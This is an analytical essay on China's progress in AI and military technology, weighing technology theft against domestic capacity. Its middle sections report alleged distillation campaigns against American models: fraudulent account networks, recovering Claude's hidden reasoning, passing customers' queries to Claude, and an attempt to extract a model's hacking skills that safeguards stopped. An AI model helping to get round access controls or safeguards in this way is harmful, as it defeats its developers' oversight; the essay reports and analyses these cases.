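In April the US government's AI testing centre, CAISI (2026), evaluated V4 Pro, a model from DeepSeek, China's best-known AI developer. CAISI put the model about eight months behind the frontier, meaning that a public American model had first matched its combined score on many tests roughly eight months earlier. Using a similar index, the research group Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by seven months on average from 2023 to the start of 2026, and that the gap stayed between four and 14 months.

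The gap is smaller in some skills. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) quotes Britain's AI Security Institute, which tested two Chinese models on hacking tasks in mid-2026. They performed about as well as American models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the institute had measured a gap of six to ten months.

In July the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding, which builds the part of a website or program that users see. On Epoch AI's index, K3 scored 158 and Fable 5 scored 163, according to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* by the Washington think tank SCSP.

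Epoch AI says that about eight points separate OpenAI's GPT-5 from GPT-5.5, so a gap of five points out of 163 is larger than it sounds as a percentage, about 3 per cent. The same caution applies to the 2.7 per cent gap that Caixin Global (2026) reports from Stanford's AI Index, and to the gap of around 3 per cent in China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). Neither percentage measures how long China would need to catch up.

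K3 was also much weaker at hacking than at coding. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a 32-step simulated attack on a company network. K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached 28.5. In another test, the best American models managed to run any code they chose on the target in about 20 of 41 tasks, and K3 never did. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the results compare underlying ability rather than what an ordinary customer could do.

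These comparisons cover only models the public can use. American laboratories also have stronger models that they have not released, so the real gap is probably wider, unless Chinese companies are holding back just as much.

### Papers, chips and stolen files

Much of what Chinese developers have learned from Americans was freely available. American researchers have published many of the basic methods, and some American companies have released open-weight models. Anyone can download the weights of such a model, which are the numbers set during training that determine how it behaves. Chinese firms have also hired engineers with American experience. None of this is theft. By 2026, some American developers were also learning from Chinese models. Fortune (2026) reports that the American laboratory Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its own model, Inkling.

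Smuggling chips breaks American export controls, but it is not technology theft, and neither is buying lithography parts illegally. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, did steal technology. He uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal account in 2022 and 2023 while secretly working with Chinese technology companies. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of them run as one supercomputer. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets.

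The verdict doesn't establish that any Chinese developer built something with the files, because the jury had to decide what Ding took and whom it was meant to benefit. The files would also have been hard to use. Much of the material concerned chips that Google designs for itself, and a company without those chips would have had to adapt it to different hardware. The friction argument should apply to files like these about as well as it does to an aircraft part.

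### How distillation works

A developer starts with a large set of tasks, such as programming problems, and sends them to a strong model, the teacher. After discarding the bad answers, the developer trains a weaker model, the student, to reproduce the good ones. A language model writes one word or piece of a word at a time, and at each step it gives every possible next word a probability. The training tries to make this number as small as possible:

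loss = −(log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *pₙ*)

Here *p*₁ is the probability that the student gave the first word of the teacher's answer, *p*₂ the probability it gave the second, and so on. A word given a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, while one given 0.9 adds only 0.11. Each round of training changes the student's weights slightly to reduce the loss. After enough examples, the student answers new tasks much as the teacher would.

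The teacher model can also grade the student model's work. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training reinforces the behaviour that scores well. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that DeepSeek used Claude to do this grading.

Distillation works best for skills that show in the text, such as the steps of a proof or the layout of a program. In a January 2025 paper on its R1 model, DeepSeek reported distilling R1 into a fairly small Alibaba model by training it on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1. The Alibaba model then solved 72.6 per cent of the problems in a hard American school mathematics contest at the first attempt. When trained by reinforcement learning instead, the same Alibaba model solved 47 per cent, and the training used much more computing power.

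The teacher's answers do not contain its weights, its makers' code or its training data. The student must also be a capable model before distillation starts, and building one takes a lot of computing power and skilled staff. This requirement is another example of absorptive capacity. Even Anthropic, which has complained most loudly about distillation, says large-scale distillation requires advanced chips. The DeepSeek researchers thought that going beyond the frontier would still take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

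Anthropic says a student model is also unlikely to inherit its teacher's safeguards. The student can learn the teacher's skills without learning to refuse the same requests.

A language model's skill resembles tacit knowledge in that even its makers could not write it down as a set of rules. Gilli and Gilli thought tacit knowledge was nearly impossible to steal. Distillation avoids this difficulty by collecting examples of the skill in use, which a model can produce by the million. A rival who can only look at a fighter aircraft gets nothing comparable.

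### Is it theft?

Ordinary distillation is not technology theft in the sense used here, because the company that owns the teacher model sends out the answers itself. Helen Toner of Georgetown University made a similar distinction in testimony to the US Senate, pointing out that Google distils its large Gemini models into cheaper ones and that academics routinely distil commercial models for research (Toner, 2026).

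The Chinese companies' conduct was different because they had no right to be customers. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and it says they got access through networks of fake accounts. Ryan Fedasiuk, a foreign-policy analyst, argues in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (2026) that the fraud is the real offence, and that Washington should punish it and leave distillation alone. AI experts quoted in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) noted that nobody holds copyright in a model's output. Anthropic also faces a charge of double standards, since it had to settle a copyright case over its own training data (Fortune, 2026).

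Extracting a model's hidden reasoning comes close to theft. Claude reasons at length before it answers, and Anthropic hides the full text from users. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) alleges that several Chinese companies found ways to recover it. The hidden reasoning is secret technical information, and bypassing a control to get it is hard to distinguish from hacking. If the allegation is true, some of the distillation in 2026 was technology theft even on a narrow definition.

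### The accusers' numbers

Anthropic made its first detailed accusation in February 2026. It said three Chinese companies had held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Its September report covers more companies and gives much larger numbers. All the figures below are minimums.

| Company | Exchanges, February report | Exchanges, September report | Period of the September count |
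|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | 151 million | May to July 2026 |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July 2026 |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July 2026 |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | Not named | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July 2026 |
| Xiaomi | Not named | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April 2026 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No figure | |

The totals cover periods of such different lengths that comparing them is misleading. Alibaba's total is more than twelve times DeepSeek's, but its daily rate was only about twice as high. Some of the growth since February may also come from better detection.

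Not every exchange with Claude was necessarily used to train another model. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude, presented its answers as the work of Kimi or DeepSeek, and saved at least some of these exchanges for training. An unknown number only served the customer. The allegation also casts doubt on Chinese models' test scores. If an outside tester used a company's online service and Claude supplied some of the answers, the score would partly reflect Claude's performance. Testers can avoid this by downloading the weights and running the model themselves.

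Anthropic competes with these companies and wants stricter export controls, so it has reasons to make the problem look large. But some of its published claims are specific enough to be embarrassing if false. It says it traced accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers. It also says MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release, which suggests that MiniMax valued the newest model's answers.

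The counts in the SCSP report of October 2026 come from Anthropic's disclosures of February and June, so they don't independently confirm those disclosures. The US government's statements are stronger independent evidence, because its agencies may have their own intelligence. In April, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, sent federal agencies a memo accusing mainly Chinese groups of "industrial-scale" distillation, as reported in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

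On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory about DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. According to MeriTalk, it said these companies had extracted billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from American models since at least late 2024. The targets included Claude and models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. *What is AI distillation?* (Kobie, 2026) reports that the agencies called distillation core to China's AI strategy. The token count can't support a claim that strong, because DeepSeek trained R1's base model on nearly 15 trillion tokens, and a few billion would be a tiny fraction of that. They could still matter a lot in the last stages of training, which use far less text.

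Beijing has denied the accusations. The Chinese embassy in Washington called the April memo "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. The three companies that Anthropic accused in February had not replied when TechInformed published its account. In July China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) said in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* that the accusations lacked "any actual evidence" and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. At least one American company, Thinking Machines, has done so. But Moonshot releases its models for others to use, while Anthropic had barred Chinese companies from using its models.

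### The dispute over Kimi K3

On 22 July 2026, six days after K3's release, Kratsios accused Moonshot of covertly distilling American models, including Fable 5. The White House also alleged that Moonshot had improperly used Nvidia chips, according to Semafor's *US says China’s Moonshot stole from Anthropic* (2026). A day earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and spoke of finding "watermarks" of American models in Chinese ones. Such watermarks would be strong evidence if outside experts could examine them.

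Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied that Fable was released publicly on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joked that training a frontier model in 15 days must be a world record. According to Axios, Fable 5 arrived in June, which would have given Moonshot a little longer. Even then, Moonshot could hardly have built most of K3 from Fable's answers. But it could have used them in a final round of training, or learned from older Claude models for months beforehand.

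Anthropic's September report fits the second possibility better. It attributes 23 million exchanges to Moonshot, but says the customer requests Moonshot passed on went overwhelmingly to Opus, a less powerful family of Claude models. The only attempt on Fable it describes in detail was by Z.ai, which wanted Fable's hacking skills and gave up because of the safeguards. There is therefore fairly good public evidence that Moonshot learned from Claude, but little that it copied Fable.

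The Decoder suggested that K3's poor hacking results support the accusation. This is plausible, because a distilled model should be weak where the model it learned from refuses to answer. But a company that mainly sells help with coding and office work would have commercial reasons to neglect hacking, so the same weakness could appear without any distillation. Anthropic also says its own experiments show that distilled reasoning can improve a model in fields that the copied answers barely mention. If so, a model's abilities don't closely match what its developer copied, and K3's weak spots reveal little about its origins.

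### Methods, researchers and chips

Chinese companies have also made advances of their own. DeepSeek's R1 paper describes how researchers gave a model problems with checkable answers and let it improve by reinforcement learning, without first training it on worked solutions. The model's score in the mathematics contest rose from about 16 per cent to more than 70 per cent. Fedasiuk attributes R1's efficiency mainly to this kind of training, and also regards Moonshot's work on teams of cooperating AI agents as homegrown.

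OpenAI was already complaining about distillation in early 2025, and R1's base model may have picked up American models' answers from the web. The experiment can't show how much those answers helped the base model. It does show that a method developed by DeepSeek's engineers produced a very large improvement. They then published the method, so American laboratories could use it too.

Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution found in 2025 that more than half of the researchers on DeepSeek's papers had never studied or worked abroad. About a quarter had spent time at American institutions, a lawful way to gain expertise that security measures at AI companies would not prevent. China produces 41 per cent of the leading AI papers, according to Caixin Global's summary of the Stanford index.

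Chinese developers' greatest shortage is computing power. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, has only about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Chips are the main constraint. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead over Huawei in usable high-speed memory, which AI chips need in large amounts, to shrink from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028. But it expects Nvidia's advantage in computing per gigabyte of that memory to grow from nearly three times to nine. Multiplying the two gives Nvidia roughly 200 times Huawei's computing output in 2026 and about 100 times in 2028.

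Chinese developers also use Nvidia chips, so they have more computing power than Huawei's output suggests. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that if the United States exported three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026, they would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

Investment and practice were enough to explain China's lead in electric cars, where it could outspend and outbuild everyone. They explain less in AI, where China has stayed within months of the frontier despite having far fewer chips. The shortage makes distillation attractive, because developers who copy another model's answers can skip trial and error already done on someone else's chips. Mahmood (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, told Congress that Chinese companies turn to such methods because they know they cannot match American capital, talent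 and chips. The shortage also gives them a strong reason to train models more efficiently, as DeepSeek did.

### How much time did distillation save?

The accusers have not put a figure on the gain from distillation. Anthropic says that distillation can bring "significant uplift" with fewer exchanges than the Chinese companies collected, but does not say how much. SCSP says that test scores alone can't separate Chinese engineering from the benefits of distillation. DeepSeek did measure a difference, 72.6 against 47 per cent, but for a small model learning from DeepSeek's own best model. A company already near the frontier has less to gain from each answer.

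The timing suggests that distillation was not the main cause of China's rise. SCSP's reading of Epoch AI's chart puts China about 26 points behind in September 2023, three in January 2025 and nine in November 2025. K3 then narrowed the gap to five points in July 2026. China did most of its catching up before or just as the known distillation campaigns began in late 2024, and it lost ground during 2025 while they continued. But a single release can move the gap by several points, and earlier distillation may have gone unnoticed.

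The differences between companies support the same conclusion. DeepSeek had by far the fewest exchanges in Anthropic's February report, yet its R1 model had brought China closest to the frontier a year earlier. Distillation also involves a delay, because developers can't copy a model's answers until they have access to it. Moonshot's own work probably contributed a good deal to K3's win over Fable 5 in front-end coding.

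The evidence doesn't support an exact figure, but I find a saving of months much easier to believe than one of years. Fedasiuk likewise expects that stopping distillation would slow Chinese progress without ending it. Saving months is still a substantial benefit when the whole gap is four to eight months. DeepSeek and Moonshot are both accused of heavy distillation and have both produced original methods, which is at odds with the sceptics' warning that copying weakens a country's own innovation. We can learn little from this evidence about whether theft helps, because most distillation takes no secrets and stealing a model's weights would bring a different kind of gain.

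American companies are now making distillation harder, which could help show how much Chinese developers have relied on it. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned in November that the lag could reach nine months. But the article's headline cites export controls and the state of China's chip industry as causes alongside the crackdown on distillation, so a wider gap would not show which of them was responsible. Tracking individual skills in the same Chinese models would be more informative. If progress slows in the skills that American companies have learned to protect but continues in the others, distillation was responsible for much of the earlier progress.

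## Why did China's ability to use foreign knowledge grow?

DeepSeek could learn from an American model's answers only because it had already built a capable model of its own. The Chinese factory that bought the right to make a British jet engine in 1975 had far less to build on, and its engineers took nearly thirty years to turn the engine into a Chinese product. China's ability to use foreign knowledge grew a great deal in between. The sceptics' forecast depends partly on whether they expected that growth.

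### Did the sceptics expect it?

Lindsay came closest to treating China's ability to use foreign knowledge as fixed. The Belfer Center brief says that China "struggles" to use foreign data, but does not discuss whether this might change. Lindsay's longer article, *The Impact of China on Cybersecurity* (2015), calls China's ability to absorb stolen data "questionable", again in the present tense. Both are about cyber conflict rather than industrial development, so the omission is understandable, but it makes them a poor basis for a forecast.

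Lindsay and Cheung allowed more for the possibility of change. Their chapter examined what China was doing to overcome the obstacles at each step from theft to finished product, and those efforts could reduce the obstacles.

The Gillis expected China to improve, but thought the task was also getting harder. They wrote in The Diplomat that a 0.1 per cent chance of engine failure is too high for a single-engine fighter. If the demands of weapons grow faster than engineers' skills, a country can improve every year and still fall further behind. The argument is coherent, but it depends on comparing two rates of growth. They gave detailed figures for the growing complexity of aircraft, while their evidence on China's skills came largely from its trouble with a few aircraft and engines.

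Other specialists had already noticed the improvement. USCC's January 2014 testimony, *Factors influencing the advancement of China's military technology*, attributed China's better weapons mainly to better manufacturing and to access to foreign technology through both trade and espionage. It described China's applied research as too weak to build modern weapons except in a few areas, such as missiles. China's air power has since reached the frontier most clearly in missiles.

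Tai Ming Cheung, Lindsay's co-author, later made the strongest case that China had become better able to use foreign knowledge. In *The Role of Technology Transfers in China's Defense Technological and Industrial Development*, Cheung, Lucyshyn and Rigilano (2019) argued that foreign technology and the arms industry's growing ability to absorb it did more than anything else to revive that industry.

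### From buying an engine to redesigning one

Chinese planners describe learning from abroad as a sequence of introducing, digesting, absorbing and re-innovating. A factory first introduces a foreign product, often making it with almost no changes. Its engineers then digest the technology by working out how it functions, and absorb it by combining it with what they already know. Finally, they re-innovate by designing a product that starts from the foreign one but may differ from it considerably. The later steps need much more research than the first.

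Cheung and colleagues also distinguish potential absorptive capacity, the ability to find and understand foreign knowledge, from realised absorptive capacity, the ability to make something with it. They think China had a fair amount of potential capacity from the 1950s to the 1990s but too little realised capacity.

Under a 1975 deal, the Xian Aero-Engine Company got a licence to make the Rolls-Royce Spey, the engine in Britain's version of the Phantom fighter. It also got machine tools and testing equipment, and it sent 400 engineers and workers to Britain for short courses. It agreed to assemble only ten engines at first. The Chinese version, the Qinling II, still took longer to arrive than Western or Russian companies usually need to develop a whole new generation of military engines. Xian took this long even with teachers and equipment that no thief would have had, so stolen drawings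 alone would have been of very little use to it.

Cheung and colleagues date China's serious work on absorbing foreign technology from the end of the 1990s. As late as 2007 Long Guoqiang, a researcher at a Chinese government think tank, complained that China was keen to bring in foreign technology but neglected to absorb it. By then the government had begun to change its policy. In 2006 eight agencies issued joint guidelines to encourage technical cooperation with other countries, send Chinese firms abroad to learn about research, and attract more foreign laboratories to China. The planners had studied Japan and South Korea, whose companies had signed "know-how contracts" giving them access to foreign blueprints, factories and engineers.

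Theft fits mainly into the first step of this sequence, but China's intelligence services have also tried to help with the second. *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats*, by the Washington technology policy think tank ITIF, describes American charges against hackers linked to the Ministry of State Security in Hainan. Staff at Chinese universities allegedly helped them recruit linguists who could interpret stolen material. Linguists would ease the problem Lindsay described, that collectors took more than anyone could read, but they couldn't replace a factory's experience.

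### Counting money and people

National statistics don't measure absorptive capacity, but they do measure some of what produces it.

| Measure | Around 2015 | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development (R&D) spending | 1.42 trillion yuan (2015) | 3.93 trillion yuan (2025) |
| R&D spending as a share of GDP | 2.07% (2015) | 2.80% (2025) |
| R&D staff, full-time equivalent | 3.76 million (2015) | 7.24 million (2023) |
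| Science and engineering doctorates awarded in a year | About 34,000 (2014) | 53,000 (2022) |
| Students returning from abroad in a year | 409,000 (2015) | 495,000 (2024) |

The 2025 spending figures come from Science and Technology Daily's *China's Capacity for Sci-tech Innovation Greatly Enhanced* (2026), and the latest doctorate figure comes from NCSES's *Science and Engineering Indicators 2026* (2026), a US government publication. The figures for staff and returning students are official Chinese statistics.

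Whether China now spends more on research than the United States depends on the rate used to convert yuan into dollars. The National Bureau of Statistics' *Communiqué on National Expenditures on Science and Technology in 2024* (2025) gives a total of 3.63 trillion yuan. At the market exchange rate, OECD (2026) puts this at about half of American spending. But a yuan buys more in China than the exchange rate suggests. The latest price comparisons treat about 3.5 yuan as worth a dollar. On that basis, China spent $1.028 trillion and the United States $1.009 trillion, according to the university association AAU. If a dollar's worth of research costs 4 yuan instead, China spent between 90 and 95 per cent of the American total.

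These adjustments use prices from the whole economy rather than the prices laboratories pay. A Chinese laboratory pays its engineers less than an American one does, but it may pay the same for an imported microscope. The true ratio is therefore probably between a half and one.

At market exchange rates, China's research spending was 8 per cent of America's in 2004, 44 per cent in 2014 and 50 per cent in 2024, according to OECD figures. These percentages overstate the gain in the first decade, when the yuan strengthened, and understate it in the second, when the yuan weakened. Even so, much of China's gain on the United States came before 2015. Research takes years to produce skilled teams, so when the sceptics were writing, China had already paid for many of the skills it would show over the next decade.

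Companies also do less research than their reported spending suggests. Zhao Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, studied a tax cut for firms whose research spending passed a threshold. They estimated that about a quarter of the research spending reported by the affected firms was other expenses relabelled as research. They also estimated that doubling genuine research would raise a firm's productivity by 9 per cent, so the remaining spending did have an effect.

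About 7 per cent of China's research money goes to basic research, according to Xinhua's *China hits record R&D spending, unveils innovation push through 2030* (2026). The American share is roughly twice that. An emphasis on development suits a country that is adapting other people's discoveries, but may become a weakness once there is less left to adapt.

The figures for people are also poor measures of skill. The staff total includes technicians and support workers, and less than half of it is researchers as the OECD defines them. China awards more science and engineering doctorates than the United States, which awarded 45,000 in 2023, but fewer than a third as many per head. Its total also omits Chinese students who earn doctorates abroad and return home.

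Most returning students have a master's degree and are not scientists, so a better source on returning scientists is *Caught in the crossfire*, a 2023 study by Yu Xie and colleagues. It used the addresses on research papers to track scientists of Chinese descent who had begun their careers in the United States. About 900 left the country in 2010 and 2,600 in 2021, by which time two-thirds of those leaving went to China. The method misses engineers in industry, who rarely publish and may know more about making things. Kao and Tadepalli report that by 2018 more than 7,000 people had joined the Thousand Talents Program, China's best-known scheme for recruiting experts from abroad. Some participants stole secrets, but most research collaboration of this kind is legitimate.

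### Leading in papers is not leading in products

The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank in Canberra, publishes a technology tracker that seems to show a much larger change. It measures each country's share of the most-cited 10% of research papers in a field. In the 2024 edition, China led in 57 of 64 technologies, up from three in the mid-2000s.

The tracker is reasonable evidence that China has many researchers who can understand the latest work in these fields, but poor evidence of what Chinese factories can make. In 2023 ASPI credited China with almost half of the leading papers on advanced aircraft engines, including hypersonic ones, yet every C919 in airline service still flies on imported engines. The hardest parts of making an engine depend on knowledge that isn't written down in papers.

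Citations may also overstate China's scientific standing. In *Paper Tiger?*, Shumin Qiu, Claudia Steinwender and Pierre Azoulay found that Chinese scientists cite their compatriots more than the size of the country's research community would predict, and that this bias is larger than in any other major country. After correcting for it, they ranked China fourth, behind the United States, Britain and Germany. The correction could be too large if Chinese scientists cite each other because the best work in their field is now Chinese.

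### Made in China 2025

In 2015 the government announced Made in China 2025, a plan to upgrade ten industries, including robotics, aerospace and information technology. It aimed for Chinese suppliers to provide 70 per cent of core components and materials by 2025. American officials came to see it as a programme for replacing foreign companies.

The plan's results look good if one counts industries. In 2024 Bloomberg's analysts judged that China led the world in five of 13 important technologies and was catching up fast in seven more. Electric cars and solar panels were among the successes. The plan worked least well for airliners and the most advanced chips, where China still depends on foreign suppliers.

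It is much less clear that the plan caused the successes. China was already buying more than a third of the world's electric cars when the plan began. In *Does "Made in China 2025" Work for China?*, Lee Branstetter and Guangwei Li (2022) studied listed Chinese companies that the plan was meant to help. These companies received more subsidies for innovation, but Branstetter and Li found little sign that they became more productive, did more research or took out more patents. The study came too early to cover the plan's later years and would miss any benefits to unlisted suppliers.

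Daniel Garcia-Macia and colleagues at the International Monetary Fund estimated in *Industrial Policy in China* (2025) that China's industrial policy as a whole costs about 4 per cent of GDP a year in subsidies, tax breaks, cheap land and cheap credit. They also estimated that it lowered the country's productivity by about 1.2 per cent by steering money and workers to less efficient firms. The 4 per cent is more than China spends on research, though the two overlap because some subsidies pay for research. However much China stole, these costs make it hard to describe its progress as a cheap shortcut.

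### The case that theft built the base

David Shedd and Andrew Badger, both former US Defense Intelligence Agency officials, give theft much more of the credit in their book *The Great Heist*. In Foreign Policy's *How Chinese Espionage Eroded U.S. Power* (2026), Badger says that the book's central question is how China rose so quickly, and that espionage "played a key role". *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI* (Magnier, 2026) reports that Shedd told a congressional committee in June 2026 that the espionage campaign was "instrumental in propelling China's rapid economic and military rise".

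The number of documented cases is the best evidence for this view. ITIF describes Yu Long, who worked at the research centre of an American aerospace company, applied to the Thousand Talents Program and wanted to "help China to mature its own aircraft engines". Long was arrested in 2014 after trying to fly to China with documents on the F-22's and F-35's engines. Long would have brought experience to China as well as the documents.

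The main weakness is Shedd's definition, which at the hearing covered academic collaboration and commercial investment as well as hacking and spying. Counting all of these as one campaign links it to nearly everything China has made, but reveals little about what theft added. Badger's examples of Chinese dominance include electric vehicle batteries, where lawful learning and practice can explain most of China's lead. The witnesses and lawmakers who pushed back at the hearing were warning against treating students and researchers of Chinese descent as suspects, which is a separate question from how much theft helped.

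One of ITIF's best examples of China building up its skills also involved no theft. In return for buying airliners from the American company McDonnell, China demanded the right to make larger and larger parts of them. As its factories learned to build nose cones and fuselages, the fuselages and aluminium skins of new Chinese fighters became better made.

A fall in hacking should have slowed China's progress if hacking was driving it. The security firm FireEye counted 60 network break-ins by Chinese groups in early 2013 and fewer than ten by mid-2016, after the US and Chinese governments had agreed not to steal commercial secrets online. Chinese industry kept advancing, but this is only weak evidence against Shedd and Badger, because the hackers may have become harder to detect and files stolen earlier would still have been useful.

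### The case for investment and competition

*Juggernaut or Embers of a Dying Fire* (2025), from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian policy institute, argues that theft alone cannot explain China's progress. It credits foreign capital and technology transfers, a capable workforce, the state's attention and demanding Chinese customers. The best evidence for such accounts comes from electric cars and small drones, where firms had to keep improving to survive and economists or competitors have described how the leaders won.

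As with Huawei, heavy research spending does not rule out theft, and a list of causes can't show how much each one mattered. The military industries are especially hard to explain on this view. *China's Defense Electronics Industry* attributes that sector's success to Chinese innovation, adapted foreign technology and large-scale espionage. This explanation is more believable than either extreme, but it does not show how much each factor contributed.

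### Ding's diffusion deficit

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, doubts that China's leading companies represent the country as a whole. Ding's *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) argues that a country gains most from a technology such as electricity or computing by spreading it throughout the economy, whoever invented it. Germany led in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but the United States gained more by spreading machine tools and basic chemical processes across its industries. Japan led in consumer electronics in the 1980s, but computers spread faster through American business.

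The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (2024) applies the idea to China and points to its slow adoption of digital factory equipment and industrial software. Productivity figures support Ding. Hammer and Yusuf's *Is China In A High-Tech, Low-Productivity Trap?* (2020) found that China's scientific advances had not yet produced the productivity gains its leaders wanted.

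Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025) debated Ding's book in *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. David Kang argued that China might catch up after all, citing Ding's own figure that higher productivity, rather than extra workers and machines, accounted for 78 per cent of China's growth from 1978 to 2007. Ding replied that China's economy was still only about 65 per cent as large as America's and that the gap in efficiency was even wider. Both can be right, because a country can improve quickly from a very low start. Daniel Drezner raised the more awkward problem that the benefits of a new technology can take decades to appear, which makes Ding's theory hard to test while it still matters.

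Some of the evidence for slow diffusion is also ageing. According to the International Federation of Robotics, more than half of the industrial robots installed worldwide in 2024 went to China. That makes robots a weak example of Chinese backwardness, though the count doesn't measure how well factories use them.

Ding's argument is about national economic power. It is less reassuring about any particular theft, because a stolen design only has to reach one capable institute and its suppliers. DJI and Huawei can be excellent at using outside knowledge even if the average Chinese factory is not. But when a product depends on hundreds of specialised suppliers, as a jet engine does, weak suppliers can still hold back a strong firm.

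### Did theft teach or displace?

Engineers who study a stolen design learn which solutions worked and what to try next, and may be better prepared for later projects. Cheung and colleagues regard reverse engineering as an essential skill for countries that are catching up. They also cite a 1985 CIA assessment, based on secret Soviet documents, that stolen Western technology could save the Soviet Union up to five years on a weapon in early research and up to two years on one nearer completion. That is a substantial saving for a country that already had a large arms industry. But Soviet officials may have exaggerated the benefits to justify the collection effort, and the estimate doesn't measure the skills engineers gained.

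Spying can also displace a country's own research, as happened to some extent in East Germany. The Soviet Union fell further behind the West in its last decades even as it stole more, but Cheung and colleagues describe the extra spying as a response to falling behind, so it may not have been the cause.

Nobody has measured either effect for China. Its research spending nearly tripled in the decade after 2015, so theft probably did not replace research on a large scale, though spending might have grown even faster without theft. Theft could still have displaced research in particular laboratories and grant programmes. ITIF describes the case of Xiaorong You, a chemist who stole formulas for the coatings inside food and drink cans. The formulas had cost their owners about $120 million to develop. She and a Chinese partner company received millions of dollars in Chinese grants to make the coatings,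 money that could have paid for original research. A US jury convicted her in 2021.

Theft probably taught Chinese engineers more about weapons than about civilian products. A Chinese carmaker can buy a competitor's car and take it apart, but export controls stop China from buying most advanced Western weapons. Stolen files may be the only detailed foreign example a missile designer sees. Even in weapons, much of China's practical training came from Russian aircraft and instructors it had paid for. To separate the effect of theft from the effect of this training, researchers would need records of which Chinese institutes received stolen files. East Germany's records of that kind became available only after the state collapsed.

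## Would stolen AI models be as hard to use as stolen aircraft designs?

An engineer with a stolen missile drawing still has to build the missile. The router code that Huawei copied from Cisco was more immediately useful, because a copied program runs as well as the original. A trained AI model is also software, so a thief who took its weights might have a working product almost at once. If so, the sceptics' record with fighter aircraft is a poor guide to the danger of model theft.

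### The case for friction

In the last paragraph of their 2019 article, Gilli and Gilli forecast that exploiting AI for military purposes "will not be easy", because countries would have to invest massively in many disciplines and learn by trial and error. They also asked whether a new industrial revolution might change how imitation works, but left that to later research. In 2019 there was little reason to steal a general-purpose AI model, and they did not discuss a theft in which the stolen file is itself the product.

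Toby Ord, an Oxford researcher, makes the strongest version of the friction argument for AI models in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025). He starts from the cost of inference, the developers' term for running a model. Newer models give better answers if they work on them for longer, but this takes more computing power. Ord imagines that training stays at about its 2025 scale while the computing power used for inference grows a hundredfold. A thief avoids the cost of training but still has to pay the full cost of running the model.

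In an invented example, a developer spends 100 units on training a model and 100 on running it. Stealing the model saves half the total. If the running cost rises to 10,000 units, theft saves 100 out of 10,100, or about 1 per cent. A given number of chips can then do only a hundredth as much work with the model.

Banerjee's *Why Steal Model Weights?* adds commercial reasons to doubt the value of stealing a model. A country with few AI chips, such as Russia, could not sell access to a stolen model as cheaply as OpenAI sells access to its own. The weights reveal a model's architecture, meaning how its parts fit together, but little about how its developer trained it. And a stolen model would not sell for much if free models were only a couple of months behind it.

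These are good reasons to doubt that a thief could build a large business on a stolen model, but they are weaker for a thief with other aims. Ord points out that somebody who wants help with only a few tasks, such as making a chemical or biological weapon, does not have to pay to run the model for millions of users. In the example, theft saves the same 100 units in both cases, but a country that could not have trained the model at any price gains much more than that saving.

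Ord's scenario may not last either. Developers also run models to produce training data, and Ord cites reports that OpenAI trained o3 partly on the output of an earlier model. Training on this data improves the weights, so anyone who stole them would get the benefit without doing the computing.

### Four kinds of secret

Toner's *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) divides the secrets of AI companies into models, algorithms, data and hardware. The table groups them slightly differently, to separate what is stored in files from what people know. The last column is a rough guide, because there are no good measurements of how fast these secrets age.

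| Secret | How much is in files | What else the thief needs | How fast it loses value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | All of it | Chips and software to run the model | Within months |
| Training code and data | Nearly all | Chips for training, and engineers to adapt the code | Code fairly fast, good data more slowly |
| Research know-how | Some of it | Researchers, data and chips for training | From weeks to years |
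| Chip designs | Nearly all | An advanced chip factory | Within a few years |

Chip designs are the closest parallel to aircraft drawings. Toner says they have limited use for a thief who lacks access to the most advanced factories, nearly all of which belong to TSMC.

Training data is easier to use because it doesn't depend on a particular machine. In April 2026 hackers took four terabytes from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American developers. Toner thinks much of it could help train advanced models, but doesn't link the attack to China.

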